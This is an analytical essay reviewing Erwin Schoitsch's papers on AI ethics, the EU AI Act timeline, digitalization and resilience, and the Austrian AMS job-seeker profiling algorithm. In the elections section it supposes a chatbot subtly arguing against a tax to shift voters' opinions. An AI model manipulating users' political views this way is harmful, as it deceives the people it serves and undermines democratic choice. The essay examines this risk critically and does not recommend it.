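The German rules were recommendations, and so were the other guidelines Schoitsch relies on. IEEE began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016 and published *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. In the passage Schoitsch quotes, its ultimate goal is eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for human well-being. The initiative also proposed a certificate for ethically designed products. A European Commission expert group issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019 as well. Such documents can help designers who want to act well, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

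Schoitsch saw this limit, and his papers of 2018, 2019 and 2020 all end with a call for "careful European and international legislation and control". The conclusion of the 2021 paper omits this call. The paper also never mentions the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that April, although Schoitsch checked the paper's web links on 4 July. The most likely reason is that the ethics chapter he reused was written before the proposal.

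The Act became law in 2024. In May 2026 the EU amended it and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
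| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act deals most directly with Schoitsch's second group. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and systems that decide on loans among the high-risk uses. Their providers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight, but not for another year. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left these duties unchanged.

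For the third group, the Act bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI, and since August 2026 it has required companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI. The December 2026 ban covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In the first group, the Commission lists robot-assisted surgery as an example of high-risk AI in products, so the Act now covers a case like the surgeon in Schoitsch's discussion of Asimov. None of these bans or duties settles whether a car should hit one person or two. They mainly govern what people may build and how they must supervise it, which is close to Schoitsch's advice to look at the humans behind the machines.

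The standards committees are still as important now that there is binding law. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets the official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

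Agreement is even harder to reach worldwide. Schoitsch reported in the 2020 article that members of the ISO and IEC groups differed even over the definition of individual human rights. He therefore suggested that perhaps it makes sense to begin with "easier" issues "in our cultural environment", a conclusion he dropped in 2021. One of his examples was synthetic speech, which can help people who have difficulty speaking but can also destroy trust in recordings.

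His observation is a good argument for the legislation he had asked for, though he does not use it as one. An international committee has to find wording that countries with different ideas of rights can all accept, whereas a parliament can settle a definition for its own territory by majority vote and have courts enforce it. However, a company selling the same machine in Europe, America and Japan may then have to satisfy three different sets of rules.

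## Whether digitalization makes society more resilient or more dependent

In 2020 Schoitsch asked whether a society that depends on technology can be resilient. The answer depends on what resilience means. A year later he defined it, borrowing from Wikipedia's account of computer networks, as the ability to maintain an acceptable level of service despite faults, attacks or disasters. An engineer can specify that level for a network, but somebody has to choose it for a whole society, and Schoitsch leaves that choice to politics and the law. The answer also depends on the kind of crisis, because a technology that helps in one can make another worse.

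### The hopeful case

Japan has an ageing population and a shrinking workforce. If too few people are left to drive buses and nurse the old, either machines take over part of the work or the services stop. Society 5.0 is a response to this problem, based on the view that society is more fragile without the technology. In a 2017 document that Schoitsch quotes, the Japanese government wants "a society where we can resolve various social challenges" by bringing IoT, AI, robots and the sharing economy into every industry and into social life. The plan goes further than Industry 4.0, the programme for networked factories, because it is meant to benefit citizens of every generation. Its supporters also hope that shared knowledge will help with global warming, scarce resources and inequality.

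The European Commission presented the European Green Deal in December 2019 in response to climate change. The Deal aims for no net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, economic growth that does not use up more resources, and "no person and no place left behind". Schoitsch reports that at least €100 billion was to go to the most affected regions between 2021 and 2027. He sees digital technology as a way to reach these goals. Smart farming and smart buildings could waste less, and vertical farms could make large cities less vulnerable when supplies fail.

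Schoitsch's most developed example, from 2018, is an imagined journey from Vienna to Hamburg, with a driverless car to the station, a high-speed train for the long stretch and another driverless car at the other end. The short car trips would suit electric vehicles, and villages could have cars on demand instead of nearly empty buses. According to AI4CSM, a European research project for which he worked on standards, he was still using the example in January 2024, with Copenhagen as the destination.

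The journey shows how separate systems could save energy together, but the saving depends on people choosing the train. Schoitsch expects them to, because someone who pays for each trip chooses more freely than someone who already owns a car. But a passenger who can sleep in a driverless car might stay in it all the way to Hamburg, and a car that fetches its passengers drives part of the way empty. Schoitsch gives no estimate of the energy saved.

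The third hopeful argument is that Covid-19 was a "turbo" for digitalization. Schoitsch takes it from a 2020 report by Crisp Research, part of the IT company Cloudflight. The report lists working from home, online lessons, remote medical consultations, streamed concerts and digital town halls. Internet traffic at the Frankfurt exchange DE-CIX peaked at a record 9.1 terabits per second.

The traffic record is good evidence of resilience in the engineering sense, since the network kept working under an unusual load. It does not show that pupils learned much, and the report itself calls the digital gap in schools "blatant". Much of the other evidence is newspaper headlines, cited for a conclusion that suits a company selling IT services. Schoitsch quotes without comment the report's claim that the problems with fake news "fade into the background", although he had twice warned that social media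 spread rumours and undermine belief in science.

Digitalization made society more resilient to an epidemic but more vulnerable to a blackout. During the pandemic, digital services replaced personal contact, which had become dangerous. But all of these services need electricity and a working network, so a long power cut would stop remote work, online lessons and online municipal services at the same time. An office that kept paper files could keep working in daylight.

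### What he warns against

Surveillance is the oldest of Schoitsch's warnings and the one he argues best. In 2018 he pointed out that the quantity of data once protected people, because nobody could sift through it all. Now that programs can do this, more data makes total control easier. He calls Orwell's "Big Brother" a weak story by comparison. Connected traffic is a practical example. Under one of the German ethics commission's rules, which he reprinted in 2019, central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable unless it safely rules out total surveillance of road users.

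Dependence is a newer theme. In 2020 Schoitsch warned against relying on technology that nobody nearby can maintain or update, and he took the lockdowns as proof that Europe depended on supply chains all over the world. This fits awkwardly with the Covid "turbo" for digitalization a few pages later, because more digital services need more chips, devices and software, much of which comes through the same supply chains.

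He also warns about military and criminal use. Drones that inspect fields and buildings can also be used in war, and the robotics behind exoskeletons for patients could equip a robot army. The European research programmes he works in explicitly exclude military applications and espionage, but this rule applies only while a project is running. Once the results are public, armies and criminals can use them.

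Schoitsch writes that politicians sometimes use threats to safety and security as an argument for more surveillance and control. The sentence appears in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers, each time without an example, and is left out in 2021. Contact-tracing apps, which several governments had introduced during the pandemic by July 2020, would have been an obvious example. Some stored the data on the phone and others on a central server, so he could have asked which designs protected health without creating a tool for surveillance.

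### How he holds both views

Schoitsch comes closest to reconciling hope and warning in the 2019 paper's passage on industrial history. Earlier industrial revolutions destroyed jobs and were often disastrous for masses of people. Schoitsch nevertheless thinks that automation has "a good chance" of benefiting everyone in the end if society is stable and politicians prevent too much inequality. Digitalization may also endanger democracy and freedom.

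This position is reasonable, but he doesn't say how much inequality is too much or which policies would spread the gains. He ends the 2020 and 2021 papers by asking whether the new technologies will lead to a resilient society and "well-being for all" if people base them on higher ethical values. That condition makes the question too easy, because few people doubt that good institutions can use technology to do good. The harder problem is what happens when the institutions are bad.

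Schoitsch finds Society 5.0 morally admirable but asks whether it suits regions with other economies, cultures and ways of thinking. Some societies may see control in a system that others accept as help. He argues that Europe is far less homogeneous than Japan, and that history shows governments as well as criminals can turn technology against citizens.

Schoitsch cites no survey or other evidence for his 2020 remark that privacy matters less in Japan, and Japanese law gives that claim little support. The European Commission recognised Japan's protection of personal data as adequate by European standards in January 2019. Attitudes in Japan may still differ from the law, but he would need to show that they do.

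By 2024 Schoitsch was more openly sceptical. According to AI4CSM's summary of his talk at the Vienna conference in January, he said that a "super smart society", in which people are part of a network that reaches from the street to the bedroom, may be an exaggerated idea. He preferred the EU's mix of subsidies, regulation and funded research.

### From surveillance to sovereignty

The emphasis in Schoitsch's abstracts changed between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 he promised an overview of a changing world that would "hopefully" be better than *Brave New World* or *1984*. The 2020 abstract still mentions Big Brother, alongside resilience. The abstract of *Autonomous Systems and Smart Environments for a Sustainable Life* (2023) presents smart technologies as a chance to build a "green" world and does not mention surveillance.

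In his 2024 keynote, Schoitsch surveys "smart environments" in which digital technology and AI support sustainability, resilience and European sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to act on its own in key industries and fields of research. In the abstract, he treats the Green Deal and sovereignty as European modifications of Society 5.0. He takes two principles from Ursula von der Leyen's political programme, that nobody should be left behind and that automation should benefit and empower people. The crises he lists include climate change, an ageing society and shortages of critical resources that lead to "critical dependencies". In the 2023 abstract he wrote only of a chance to shape the future, and he now adds "but no chance without risk".

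Schoitsch's 2024 concern with European sovereignty extends his 2020 worry about distant suppliers, which the shortages of the pandemic years made easier to defend. His concern in 2018 was different: he feared for citizens watched by states or companies. Producing more in Europe would reduce its dependence on others for materials and technology but do little about surveillance, since a camera made in Europe can watch people as well as an imported one. Local production does not always make supplies safer, either. If a continent makes all its chips in one region, a flood or power failure there could disrupt its supply, so buying from several countries may protect it better.

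### The job-seeker algorithm

Schoitsch supports his warnings with cases from the news and from research, some of which can be checked. For example, he writes that older women were "skipped out of the search for jobs" by an employment service's algorithm, without an individual check of their qualifications. He names no country, but the description fits a system that Austria's employment service, the AMS, was testing at the time.

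*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system estimated each person's chances of finding work. The system added and subtracted points for personal characteristics and turned the total into a probability. An example model that the developer, Synthesis, published in 2018 subtracted 0.14 points for being a woman and 0.70 for being 50 or older. A woman of 55 therefore started 0.84 points behind a man under 30 with the same record. Care duties counted only for women, and the head of the AMS justified this by saying that such duties hardly affected men's prospects.

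The estimate put people into one of three groups:

| Group | Estimated chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Over 66% for at least three months' work within seven months | Less, because they should find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | Most |
| C | Under 25% for at least six months' work within two years | Less, with supervision by an outside institution |

A lower score could be an advantage. A woman whose short-term chance fell from 70 to 60 per cent because of her age would have moved from group A to group B and become eligible for more help. People who fell into group C had the most to lose, but they still had access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. They lost access to expensive specialised training.

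Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), describes the score as a starting point for a conversation between adviser and client. If the client disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this. The system did not take into account motivation, debt, addiction or housing, which advisers had to judge for themselves.

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to make it compulsory for advisers. The authority saw no sufficient legal basis for it and feared that advisers with little time would simply adopt the score. A federal court lifted the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment three years later. On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for the AMS again, finding that the advisers made the decisions themselves.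 According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), this left the authority only an extraordinary appeal.

The court ruled for the AMS too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete its data and development work in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested, and that it will not revive the project.

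Schoitsch was right that the model gave older women lower scores, and partly right about qualifications. The model used only three levels of education, and advisers handled the details. But the score was used to ration support and did not remove anyone from the job search. The head of the AMS also describes the method as regression, an older statistical technique, and says one would probably use AI today.

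Schoitsch lists the AMS case under "biased training datasets", which suggests that better data would have solved the problem. The AMS responded to such criticism by saying that its model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If that is true, the data were accurate and employers were treating older women worse. The dispute is then about whether an employment office should use an accurate forecast of unfair treatment to decide who gets help, which better data cannot settle.

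### Social media and isolation

Schoitsch's evidence that social media isolate people is a 2017 study by Brian Primack and colleagues. In 2014 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,787 Americans aged 19 to 32. The participants reported how much time they spent on 11 platforms, how often they visited them and how isolated they felt. The odds of feeling more isolated were about twice as high among the quarter who spent the most time on the platforms as among the quarter who spent the least. They were more than three times as high among the quarter who visited most often as among the quarter who visited least often.

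Schoitsch reports the finding correctly but lists it among the harms that social media cause, and the study cannot show that social media cause loneliness. Primack and colleagues questioned each participant only once, so they could not tell whether the loneliness or the social media use came first. Lonely people may turn to social media for company, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may lead to both. To show cause, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use social media less and compare them with a group who carried on as before.

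He then makes an even weaker claim, that the PISA tests, which compare the school skills of 15-year-olds across countries, demonstrate that new media have destroyed many abilities. A falling test score shows that pupils are doing worse, but not whether phones, teaching or something else is responsible.

### AI and elections

In 2021 Schoitsch feared that AI could influence elections with unprovable information "to an extent unknown before", but he offered no measurements. How serious the danger is depends on how far such a system can shift voters' opinions and how many voters it reaches.

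Suppose a chatbot subtly argued against a tax whenever the subject came up. If three in ten voters used it and support for the tax fell by one percentage point among them, support among all voters would fall by 0.3 points. That could decide a close referendum on the tax, but it would matter less in a general election, because people who change their minds on one policy do not always change their vote.

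Forged recordings and invented news, which are closer to what Schoitsch had in mind, could spread further than chatbot conversations, because people who never use a chatbot can still see them and pass them on. But opponents can also expose a public forgery more easily than a claim made in a private conversation, which no one else sees. Schoitsch doesn't say how many voters believe a typical forgery or how many still believe it after a correction, and estimating the danger would require both figures.

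### "Maybe, one day"

In the abstracts of 2019, 2020 and 2021, Schoitsch writes that tasks and services are passing to autonomous systems, and that "control of our lives" may follow, "maybe, one day". In 2021 he adds that this is a considerable risk to democracy, human independence and human rights.

None of the papers argues that machines will pursue their own aims and that people will be unable to stop them, though the phrase could mean this. Schoitsch does not explain how a machine would acquire such aims or why its operators could not switch it off. He comes closest in a 2018 list, which includes a European Parliament resolution of January 2017 that called for "kill switches" in robots, but he does not discuss the resolution.

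It could also mean that other people will control us through machines. The passages on surveillance, robot armies and governments that exploit security threats support this reading, and so does Schoitsch's advice to look at the humans behind the robots. He has real arguments here, but they concern the power of states and companies. For that kind of control, "maybe, one day" is too cautious, because he says in 2020 that most people are unaware how far surveillance already goes, even in Western democracies.

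A third possibility is that people gradually stop making decisions that they are still formally entitled to make. The word "dependency" in the papers suggests this, and the Austrian employment service (AMS) shows how it might happen. An adviser who accepted every score would have given up the decision without anyone taking it from her. According to PPC Land, the AMS monitored how often advisers changed the scores so that it could intervene if they stopped using their own judgment. Schoitsch does not name decisions that people have already handed over or explain why they could not take them back, and he would need to do both to make the same case for society as a whole.
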